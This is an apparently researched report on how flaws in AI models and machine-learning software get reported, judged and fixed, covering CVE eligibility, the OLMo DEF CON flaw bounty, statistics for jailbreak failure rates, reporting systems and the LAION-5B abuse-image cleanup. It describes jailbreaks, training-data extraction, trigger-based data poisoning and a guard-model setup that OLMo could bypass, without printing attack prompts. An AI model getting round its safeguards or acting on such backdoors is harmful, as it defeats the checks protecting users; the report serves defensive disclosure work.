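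Reports of bias can be selective. A tester might publish ten insulting pictures of one group and leave out 90 harmless ones. A developer might also dismiss a sound report by saying that the model works within its normal error rate, which outsiders may be unable to check. A measurable promise helps with both problems. For example, the developer of an image generator could promise that its pictures of doctors will match the demographics of American doctors.

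Reports of harmful behaviour are easier to check when the model is open, because anyone can run the same version again and count the failures. A company can change a hosted model without telling anyone, after which nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem.

The same openness makes problems harder to fix. Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. OpenAI could use that time to change its service for every user at once. An open model's developer could use it to prepare a new version, but everyone who kept the old one would still have a model that could repeat its training data. This is probably one reason Nguyen and colleagues found few solutions to model and data problems in developers' discussions.

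### Whether model behaviour can receive a CVE identifier

Harmful model behaviour usually can't be given a CVE identifier, because the CVE Program's rules require a vulnerability to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers for its own products but excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), invented facts and other problems with a model's behaviour or content, which it asks people to report through separate channels.

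NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument for this position. NVIDIA proposes two questions:

- Has the model failed at its intended task in a way that breaks a security promise?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA almost always answers no to both. Someone who can query a model without limits can extract some training data from nearly any model or find a jailbreak that works on it, so an identifier for one model would only restate a known weakness of nearly all models. NVIDIA compares this to an application that passes a stranger's commands to a database, where the application needs fixing because the database is working as intended.

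NVIDIA allows one possible exception, which is when an attacker plants poisoned examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever it sees a hidden trigger. The defect is then in a specific file, and an identifier could help people avoid it. A scanner could recognise the original file by its checksum, but not a modified copy that still responded to the trigger.

Past decisions about whether to assign a CVE identifier don't follow one clear rule. CVE-2019-20634 covers a flaw in Proofpoint's email filter, which revealed enough about its scores for attackers to build a copy and practise their attacks on it. When another team found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a notice, but the finding got no CVE identifier.

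A working group of the CVE Program has since drafted guidance on when problems in AI products should get an identifier. According to CVE Board minutes, the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications that use models. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) agrees that attacks such as poisoning fall outside CVE's traditional scope, but treats this as a reason to modernise how people share information about vulnerabilities.

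NVIDIA's case is strong with respect to scanners. A CVE record is most useful when it leads to an update, and a jailbreak may have no fixed version to install. But NVIDIA assumes that someone has built an application around the model and can add a filter. A person who runs a downloaded model on a laptop may have no filter, and the developer of a small chat program can't add one for a problem they never hear about. If CVE records don't cover these flaws, users need some other warning.

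### The OLMo bounty of 2024

In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, tried out flaw reporting on its open language model OLMo at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days. They submitted 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

The organisers gave OLMo a model card with deliberately unachievable claims. According to the card, the model supported all common uses of a language model, while a second model, WildGuard, prevented harmful ones. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged each report by three criteria:

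- **Significance:** does the problem matter?
- **Evidence:** do the data support the claim?
- **Consistency:** does the behaviour contradict the model card?

Most participants tested OLMo through a web page that recorded every prompt and answer, so they couldn't show only the failures. Judges began with quick checks and sent most reports back at that stage because the problem wasn't significant enough. They most often objected that a participant had demonstrated one example of a known weakness without showing that the model failed systematically.

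During the first day, the panel raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, for showing that the model card needed a correction, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. It also added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that made OLMo contradict its card. Participants could produce jailbreaks in bulk and soon flooded the panel with $50 claims. The judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the day.

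One security engineer was frustrated by both the original standard and the later restriction, but he kept talking to the judges and learned to build a stronger case. He earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. A participant's account published by AI Village reports the same total, from two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. The participant concluded that a solid case needed at least 100 different prompts.

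McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports the panel accepted, but the payments imply a range. If nobody else won a special prize, the remaining $5,050 paid for between 11 and 101 reports. Including the engineer's nine, between 20 and 110 of the 200 reports were paid.

#### What the panel accepted

A policy researcher got OLMo's model card changed without attacking the model. The card's broad claims implied that OLMo could give legal advice, and the researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes invented the law. The Allen Institute had already ruled out this use in a document the participants hadn't received, and the panel added the restriction to the card.

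McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes it much less likely that responsible users will repeat two earlier incidents, in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that other chatbots had invented. That seems optimistic. The updated model card helps a company that reads it before choosing a model, but a lawyer using a chatbot built on OLMo may never see it, and OLMo still gives legal advice.

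The reports also led the panel to discover a mistake in how the organisers had connected the two models. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent it back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore. A fixed refusal message would have been safer. Participants couldn't see this, so they couldn't tell whether they had found a weakness in OLMo, in WildGuard or in the link between them. Anyone who reports a problem with a chatbot built from several open models faces the same difficulty.

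#### What overloaded the panel

Two hundred reports in two days would be a lot even for software flaws, and McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small scientific peer review. Several things added to the work:

- The organisers had only three months to prepare and had to combine four separate pieces of software.
- Participants had received little guidance, so the judges spent much of their time explaining what a good report looks like.
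- The software had no way for participants to label each answer as harmful or harmless. The authors consider this the most valuable feature to add, since the automatic scoring they tried caused more confusion than it resolved.
- Some participants made claims that their own data contradicted.
- Some answers were harmful in one country and acceptable in another, or depended on why the user had asked.
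- Judges needed specialist knowledge, for example to decide whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance.

The paper suggests that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use should rule out that use and train the model to refuse it. This would be a sensible limit for a small team, though it also gives developers a way to avoid hard questions.

The authors ran the event and judged the reports, so their paper mostly gives the judges' view. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because reporters and judges could talk face to face and volunteers helped participants make their case. A developer who receives reports by email would lack most of this help.

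### Twelve failures in 200 trials

The OLMo judges wanted evidence of a systematic failure. For example, suppose a model card says that the model refuses to help people buy prescription medicines without a prescription. A tester writes 10 requests for this kind of help, sends each one 20 times, and finds that the model complies in 12 of the 200 trials, or 6%.

The true rate could be higher or lower. One common way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval:

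(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.06), n is the number of trials (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 3.5% to 10.2%. Whether that shows a flaw depends on what the developer promised:

| Promise in the model card | What 12 failures in 200 show |
|---|---|
| The model always refuses | A clear violation, which one confirmed failure would have been enough to prove |
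| It refuses at least 99% of the time | Strong evidence of a violation, since two failures or fewer would be typical |
| It refuses at least 95% of the time | Too little evidence, since a model that fails exactly 5% of the time would do this badly in 30% of such tests |
| It "is designed to refuse" | Nothing definite until the developer says how many failures are acceptable |

#### Repeated prompts are weaker evidence

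The interval treats the 200 trials as independent, but the tester used only 10 different requests. If each request produced one or two failures, the model has a general weakness. If all 12 failures came from one request, that request caused a failure in 60% of its trials and the other nine caused none.

In the second case, the tester has shown that one of 10 requests can defeat the model. With so few requests, the confidence interval for that share runs from about 2% to 40%. Repeating the same 10 prompts another 1,000 times would barely narrow it. The tester would need more wordings, which may be why the DEF CON participant recommended 100.

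Grading errors can also inflate the failure count. If the tester wrongly marks 3% of refusals as compliance, about six of the 12 failures could be mistakes. A second person should therefore grade the answers without seeing the first person's marks.

#### Reproducing the result

A maintainer who tries the requests 20 times may see no failures and conclude that the report is wrong. If the true failure rate is 6%, 20 trials will produce no failures 29% of the time (0.94²⁰). It takes 49 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 85 if the true rate is 3.5%. Different hardware can produce different text even with the same random seed, so the maintainer should compare failure rates rather than expect identical answers.

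The report needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The entries below continue the example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact model | The page and revision on Hugging Face, and whether it is the original or a compressed copy |
| Software | llama.cpp, with its build number, and the graphics processor |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, the random seeds, the full system prompt, and no guard model |
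| Requests | All 10, with a note that the tester wrote them before starting |
| Results | 12 of 200 overall, the count for each request, and all 200 answers |
| Grading | "Complied" means that the answer names a seller or a way to avoid the prescription check; two people graded every answer |
| Broken promise | The sentence in the model card |
| Publication | Who else has received the report, and when the tester plans to publish |

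If the failures came from a modified copy of a model, the tester should run the same test on the original. If the original refuses every time, whoever made the copy is the better person to contact. If both fail at similar rates, the original developer and the makers of other copies need to know. It is safer to send the requests that caused the failures privately, since they could work on all of those copies.

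A fix also needs a proper test. If the developer retrains the model and sees six failures in 200 trials, the rate has apparently halved from 6% to 3%, but a difference this small could easily be chance. Reliably detecting such a drop takes about 750 trials of each version. Even with no failures in 200 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Cattell and colleagues recommend keeping the test data and repeating the test on later versions, because a flaw can return.

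### Getting a report to everyone affected

One jailbreak may work on models from many developers. A tester who wants to warn them all has to find each developer's form, learn its rules and enter the same information again.

Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four, run by or for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accept reports only about the company's own products. The other eight accept reports about any system, but several are public incident databases whose operators can't fix the reported problems. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Three systems allow anonymous reports.

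#### The proposals

Cattell and colleagues want developers to publish a fuller model card and a standard form for reports. The developer first checks whether the submitted answers support the claim, then whether the behaviour contradicts the card. A developer can reject a report because its statistics are weak, or ask for more data. The reporter can appeal to independent experts, who may see confidential data that the developer won't show the reporter.

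The card would also expand to include a new use once enough people rely on it, even if the developer never planned it. Developers would then find it harder to avoid reports by keeping the card short, but someone would have to set the threshold and measure how people use models they run privately.

The OLMo event was meant to test this framework. It tested the model card and the evidence requirements, but it is less clear that it tested independent appeals. Volunteers helped participants argue their case, but representatives of OLMo's own safety programme made the decisions.

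*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that a coordination centre label each report and that organisations subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta could follow "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency could follow everything that affects cybersecurity. The paper also recommends legal protection, known as safe harbour, for testers who act in good faith. Testers can run open models on their own computers without an account that the developer could suspend, but they may still worry about the model's licence or about laws against possessing what it produces.

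Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a system that accepts reports of every kind of flaw, an approach drawn from their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. A reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves sexual abuse of children. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

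The system then produces a file that other software can read and suggests where to send it. The reporter can download the file or send it to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

#### Adoption so far

Hugging Face helped develop FLARE-AI and employs one of the project's lead authors. CERT/CC, MITRE, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also contributed, and several partners have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Meta and NVIDIA, and asked security researchers to test early versions using real flaws they had found.

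This shows interest, but the paper has no measurements yet of whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Partners that agree to receive reports haven't promised to act on them. The paper leaves for later the problem of flaws that spread when people train a model further, which matters a great deal for open models. A report about a popular base model might reach its developer automatically, but not the hundreds of people who have published modified copies.

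#### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to FLARE-AI is that sending one report to many recipients saves the reporter time but requires each recipient to review it. If 20 developers spend two hours each, the low end of Robinson's estimate for security reports, one submission takes up 40 hours. AI tools could also fill in the form as easily as they write bug reports.

Longpre and colleagues reply that detailed, standardised reports are quicker to assess, and that reporters choose the recipients. That helps when reporters are honest, but careless ones could still send every report to every recipient, and the paper acknowledges that the system needs controls against abuse. A coordinator that tested each report once and passed it on would save more work, if someone paid for the testing. Longpre and colleagues also accept that small developers may lack the means to connect their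 systems, and a hobbyist with one model page can't set up an expert panel.

FLARE-AI sorts reports after accepting them, so a security team and a database of social harms can each take the ones that suit them. This partly answers the objection that accepting every flaw leaves the scope too vague, but sorting doesn't settle whether a given answer is harmful. Longpre and colleagues admit that any list of flaws reflects particular values.

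Duplicate reports are hard to recognise because a jailbreak still works after small changes in wording. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that such variations could flood the reporting system, and suggested software that compares the meaning of reports instead of their exact text. Duplicates are less wasteful here than in software, where a second report of the same coding error adds little. A second tester's 200 trials can narrow the estimate of how often a model fails, provided that both testers used the same version and settings.

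### The abuse images in LAION-5B

Datasets have similar problems, and LAION-5B is the best-known case. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, published a list of more than 5.85 billion links to online images with their captions. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The list itself contained no images (LAION, 2023), but anyone who used it to download pictures could download illegal ones.

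In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse through the list. Outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. The researchers compared the images with digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known abuse material, and analysed the images themselves. They worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities to report the original links to the police, according to Fortune (2023).

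LAION withdrew LAION-5B and a smaller dataset, LAION-400M, on 19 December 2023, the day before the Stanford group published its findings. The withdrawal was quicker than most software fixes because LAION only had to stop offering the files. Producing a safe replacement took more than eight months, until 30 August 2024.

According to LAION (2024), child-protection groups in Britain and Canada and the Stanford researchers gave LAION lists of link and image hashes for the new version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION could use these to remove matching entries without looking at the images. The Decoder reported that it removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. Many probably no longer worked. The total is lower than the 3,226 suspected images, perhaps because some turned out to be harmless or several shared a link.

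The removed links made up about one in 2.6 million of the dataset's entries. A random check of 10,000 entries would have had a 0.4% chance of finding even one, so an ordinary quality check would almost certainly have missed the problem. LAION's own filters also missed these links. Dataset maintainers need the hash lists held by child-protection organisations, so they have to work with those organisations before publication and not only after a complaint.

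Possessing or sending child sexual abuse material can be a crime even when it is evidence, yet only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined gave reporters any guidance on it. FLARE-AI stops such a report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Child-safety experts advised the project to separate the evidence from the warning to the developer. Reporters should send the evidence to an organisation such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, following its instructions. They can send the developer a short warning that names the model or dataset and includes no images, prompts or links.

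People who had already downloaded LAION-5B kept the old list of links. They can use information published with Re-LAION-5B to find and delete the matching entries from their own versions, but only if they hear about the problem and know that their dataset came from LAION-5B. Deleting links also doesn't remove what already-trained image generators learned from the pictures.

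## Measuring how well projects respond

Finding out whether machine learning projects generally respond worse than other open-source projects requires counting how many reports each group received, how many it fixed and how long the fixes took. Individual cases, such as LAION's quick withdrawal of its dataset or Ollama's silence, can't show a general difference.

### A direct comparison of huntr reports

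Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Poster*, used 6,427 bug bounty reports from huntr to try to measure how well projects respond. They found that 50.5% of vulnerabilities in AI and machine learning projects had a fix, compared with 99.7% in other projects.

| | AI and machine learning projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2023 to February 2025 | September 2021 to September 2023 |
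| Vulnerabilities fixed | 50.5% | 99.7% |
| Reports reviewed within two weeks | 2.2% | 51% |
| Reports rated high or critical | 72% | 43% |

The last two figures for other projects come from *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*, an earlier paper by the same team. That paper also includes HackerOne reports, so the comparison isn't exact.

Reviewing an AI or machine learning report took 85.7 days on average, and 81.5% of the reviews took between one and three months. The NVD was missing 44.4% of the CVE identifiers assigned to these flaws.

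Ayala and Garcia suggest that flaws in AI software are more complex and therefore harder to fix. That may be true, but their figures can't show it, because huntr's rules and the way they selected reports could produce much of the gap.

### Why the two groups are hard to compare

The biggest problem in measuring responses is that outsiders could not see every report. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* found that reports generally stayed hidden until maintainers had reviewed them and provided a fix. Researchers who can see only fixed vulnerabilities will overestimate how often vulnerabilities are fixed. Under its later guidelines, huntr published reports automatically after 90 days, so unfixed vulnerabilities became visible too.

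Suppose each group receives 100 valid reports and fixes 50 of them. If huntr publishes only the fixed reports from the first group, a researcher sees 50 reports and a fix rate of 100%. If it publishes everything from the second group, the researcher sees 100 reports and a fix rate of 50%. These figures nearly match those in the poster, even though the maintainers in this example performed equally well. The true rates may still have differed, because nobody outside huntr knows how many unfixed reports from the earlier years stayed hidden.

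The 90-day rule probably also affected the review times. Ayala and Garcia list the report date and disclosure date among the data they collected, but not the date of a maintainer's decision. Their average of 85.7 days may therefore mostly measure how long huntr waited before publishing. Given the shares in the other time ranges, reports in the one-to-three-month range must have averaged roughly 64 to 84 days, compared with about 60 if they were evenly spread. Huntr's staff were also supposed to rule within 45 days if a maintainer didn't respond, so many decisions should have come well before publication.

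Some of the "unfixed" vulnerabilities may not have needed a fix. The researchers also collected reports that reviewers had marked as informative, not applicable or spam, and they calculated the fix rate for vulnerabilities with a severity rating, which a report can have without being valid. In LangChain's huntr queue, for example, seven reports that reviewers marked as informative were still rated critical. The poster doesn't explain how the researchers handled such cases.

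Huntr's records could also be out of date. Ventuzelo (2025), in *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, describes seven vulnerabilities in Ollama that his team found between October 2024 and February 2025 and reported through huntr. Several reports waited months for triage, and some fixes were incomplete or unannounced. A researcher relying on huntr could miss an unannounced fix or count an incomplete one as a success.

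Severity may explain part of the difference in speed. In a survey for the team's earlier paper, 46 of 49 maintainers agreed that vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers take longer to resolve, most often because they are more complex and severe. The AI group had a much larger share of high and critical ratings. However, huntr paid far more for those ratings, so reporters had a reason to exaggerate severity.

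The poster's figures for other projects are also inconsistent. It reports that maintainers fixed 99.7% of vulnerabilities, which leaves 0.3% unfixed, but elsewhere it gives the unfixed share as 0.03%. This looks like a misplaced decimal point and barely affects the comparison.

Ayala and Garcia call their results preliminary. The summary of Ayala's later talk, *Highlighting the Uniqueness and Prevalence of OSS AI/ML Vulnerabilities*, repeats the main themes but adds no figures. Ayala's website lists a September 2025 talk on the subject but no full paper, though its updates end in October 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of both groups over the same period.

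Huntr accepted both kinds of project before August 2023, so its older public reports could help with such a comparison. They would be more useful for comparing speed than fix rates, since unfixed reports from that time are mostly missing.

### Why so many identifiers were missing

The share of CVE identifiers missing from the NVD reflects public notice, which maintainers only partly control. In the earlier dataset, 24 of 1,647 bug bounty reports with a CVE identifier (1.5%) had no NVD entry. The later share of 44.4% is much higher, even allowing for the different periods.

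Ayala and Garcia partly blame NIST, which they say stopped taking in CVE records in 2024. But NIST's backlog that year was mainly in adding scores and product data to records, which can appear in the NVD without them.

Slow publication by huntr, which is itself a CNA, could also explain some of the missing AI entries. When the earlier paper's researchers asked MITRE about 47 missing identifiers from advisories and bug bounties, MITRE attributed most of the gaps to CNAs that hadn't yet published the records. In such cases, a maintainer might have accepted a report and fixed the flaw promptly, yet still appear to have failed to warn users.

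Missing records can have serious effects. One of the 47 identifiers was for a critical flaw in dompdf, a library that creates PDF files. Two years after the flaw became public, the CVE record was still an empty placeholder and GitHub's database had no advisory for it. Of 100 popular projects that used dompdf, 61 still allowed a vulnerable version.

### Other evidence on machine learning projects

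*An Exploratory Study of Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Deployment Projects* (Rahman, Skjellum and Zhang, 2025) examined 149 vulnerabilities in 12 open-source projects for deploying models. It classed 25 as critical and 43 as high severity, together 46% of the total. The most common potential consequence, at 62.4%, was unauthorised access to the system. Only 4% of the vulnerabilities could make the system unavailable.

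One example was a default setting in Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data and machine learning tasks, that gave all users unnecessary privileges. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 in GitHub's database. The developers fixed it by changing the default to deny access.

Rahman and colleagues didn't measure response times or fix rates. They used only GitHub's published advisories and selected only projects that had some, so a project that ignored every report would not appear in the study. The average of about 12 advisories per project is also ambiguous, because a long list may mean the code has many flaws or the maintainers disclose them conscientiously.

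*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) reports much better results than the huntr comparison. It examined 890 known vulnerabilities in packages used by 52 language-model projects. Developers had fixed 68.9% before disclosure and another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, while 3.1% had no fix.

That result can't be applied to machine learning projects in general either. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 71% of the vulnerabilities, and the last two are general-purpose tools. The unfixed flaws were in less popular projects, with a median of about 13,000 GitHub stars, compared with 63,000 for the fixed ones. Many of the flaws were also several years old, so developers had more time to fix them than they had for huntr's recent reports.

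Fix rates also vary enormously with the way reports reach a project. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared several programmes, most of which are not specific to machine learning:

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz, which tests open-source programs automatically, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
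| syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel automatically, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic's findings, reviewed by a security firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic's findings, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The programmes differ in the age, severity and accuracy of their reports, so the table doesn't prove that careful selection causes more fixes. But with a range from 5% to 94%, it is risky to explain the huntr gap by the type of software alone.

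Lbath and colleagues also found little change in how long fixes take. In a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, but it covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. Chrome was faster, at 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 in 2026.

These figures cover only vulnerabilities that developers fixed. Ollama's download crash, which Zero Day Initiative published without a fix, would not count towards the median. The 2026 data also don't include separate times for machine learning projects, so they can't show whether those projects are slower.

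### What to measure in one project

Someone deciding whether to rely on a project can look at five measures, but any one of them alone can make a poor response look good.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reply | Days until a person answers, ignoring bots | Months of silence may follow a quick thank-you |
| Time to decision | Days until a maintainer accepts or rejects the report | Rejecting everything at once gives an excellent result |
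| Share fixed | Confirmed vulnerabilities with a released fix, divided by all confirmed vulnerabilities | A project may confirm only those it has already fixed |
| Share still open | Reports still open after 90 days, divided by all reports at least 90 days old | Closing reports without a fix lowers the share |
| Notice to users | Days from the fixed release to an advisory that scanners can read | The project may publish no advisory for some flaws |

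Two earlier cases show why one measure isn't enough. llama.cpp closed Cyera's Android reports the same day, so it would score very well on time to decision, but Cyera still considered the flaw only partly patched months later. Ollama's memory leak would count as fixed, but users waited about ten weeks for notice.

How quickly users are notified also varies greatly between flaws. In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured the time from the first fixed release to GitHub's review of the advisory. This review allows Dependabot to send alerts. Their figures below are for advisories published after June 2022.

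| Where the advisory came from | Half took longer than | A tenth took longer than |
|---|---|---|
| The project itself, on GitHub | 2 days | 79 days |
| The NVD | 28 days | 673 days |

The median was two days, but one in ten advisories from projects took at least 79 days. A project should therefore report its slowest cases as well as its typical ones.

Segal and colleagues also built a simple model of the review queue. In the model, the average wait falls from 129 days to 67 if the share of advisories that first pass through the NVD drops from 47% to 10%. This assumes GitHub's reviewers could work just as quickly after the change. Even so, the result suggests that maintainers can help users considerably by publishing their own advisories.

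Delays can be far longer. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) found that disclosure came an average of 756 days after the patch, with a median of 599. Its researchers deliberately selected vulnerabilities with long delays, so these figures don't describe typical projects, but they show that projects can have a high fix rate and still disclose vulnerabilities very late.

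### Ten reports, four of them still open

Suppose a project received ten reports, all 120 days ago. It closed six, after 5, 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 days, and four are still open. The average for the closed reports is:

(5 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 60 + 90) / 6 = 36 days

A maintainer could truthfully write that the project closes reports in 36 days on average, even though half of all reports were still open after day 60 and 40% are open now. The last two figures would give someone about to send a report a much better idea of what to expect.

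The 36-day average leaves out the reports that have waited longest. Each of the four open reports has already taken 120 days, so the average for all ten must be at least:

(215 + 4 × 120) / 10 = 69.5 days

The final average will be higher, but nobody can calculate it until the last report closes.

Leaving open reports out of the average also penalises a project for clearing its backlog. If the maintainers closed the remaining four reports on day 150, their published average would rise from 36 days to 81.5, but it would stay at 36 if they left them open.

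The median time to close, among closed reports, has the same weakness. At 25 days, it is even shorter than the mean. A better headline figure is the share of all reports closed within a fixed time, which here is 40% within 30 days and 60% within 90 days.

### Allowing for recent reports

Reports arrive at different times. A report that arrived yesterday shouldn't count as a failure to respond within 90 days, but dropping every open report would bring back the original bias.

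The simplest solution is to include only reports at least 90 days old, whether open or closed. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of 120,918 public bug reports from 101 projects, including some in machine learning. The rule excluded 29% of the reports that involved AI but only 7% of the others, because AI use had grown recently. Without it, AI-related reports would have looked more neglected simply because they were newer.

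Liu and colleagues also compared reports from the same project and the same three-month period. People who encountered a bug themselves and used AI to help report it were 3.3 percentage points less likely to see it closed within 90 days. Closure rates for reports that involved AI in any way didn't differ significantly from the rest. The study didn't compare machine learning projects with others, but the same method could be used to do so.

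A project that doesn't want to discard its recent reports can use the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients have been in a study for less time than others. It estimates the share still open after time t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Each bracket represents a day, up to t, on which at least one report closed. Here d is the number of reports that closed that day, and n is the number still open and under observation just before then.

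Suppose two of the four open reports in the example arrived 40 days ago and the other two arrived 120 days ago. The closed reports are unchanged.

| Days after arrival | Reports open and under observation (n) | Closed (d) | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 30 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 60 | 4 | 1 | 45% |
| 90 | 3 | 1 | 30% |

The two recent reports count until day 40 and then leave the calculation, so n falls from seven at day 30 to four at day 60. The estimate of 30% lies between two cruder ones, 40% from treating the recent reports as still open at day 90 and 25% from leaving them out.

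The method assumes that maintainers will handle recent reports about as quickly as older ones. That may be wrong if reports surge, as they did at curl in October 2026, or if an important maintainer leaves. In either case, it is better to show each quarter's reports separately.

Ten reports per project are too few for a reliable ranking. If a project closes six out of ten within 90 days, the 95% Wilson interval for its underlying rate runs from about 31% to 83%, so another project that closes eight out of ten may not be any better.

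### Figures that projects could publish

Outsiders usually can't calculate these measures because the reports are private. Without revealing any vulnerability, maintainers could publish how many reports they received each quarter and how many of those were fixed, rejected or still open after 90 days. Listing duplicates separately would keep them from inflating the share of rejected reports.

OpenClaw's count for 30 April includes 28 undecided reports, which shows that the backlog was small. But it gives no response times, so readers can't tell whether those reports had arrived that week or had been open since January.
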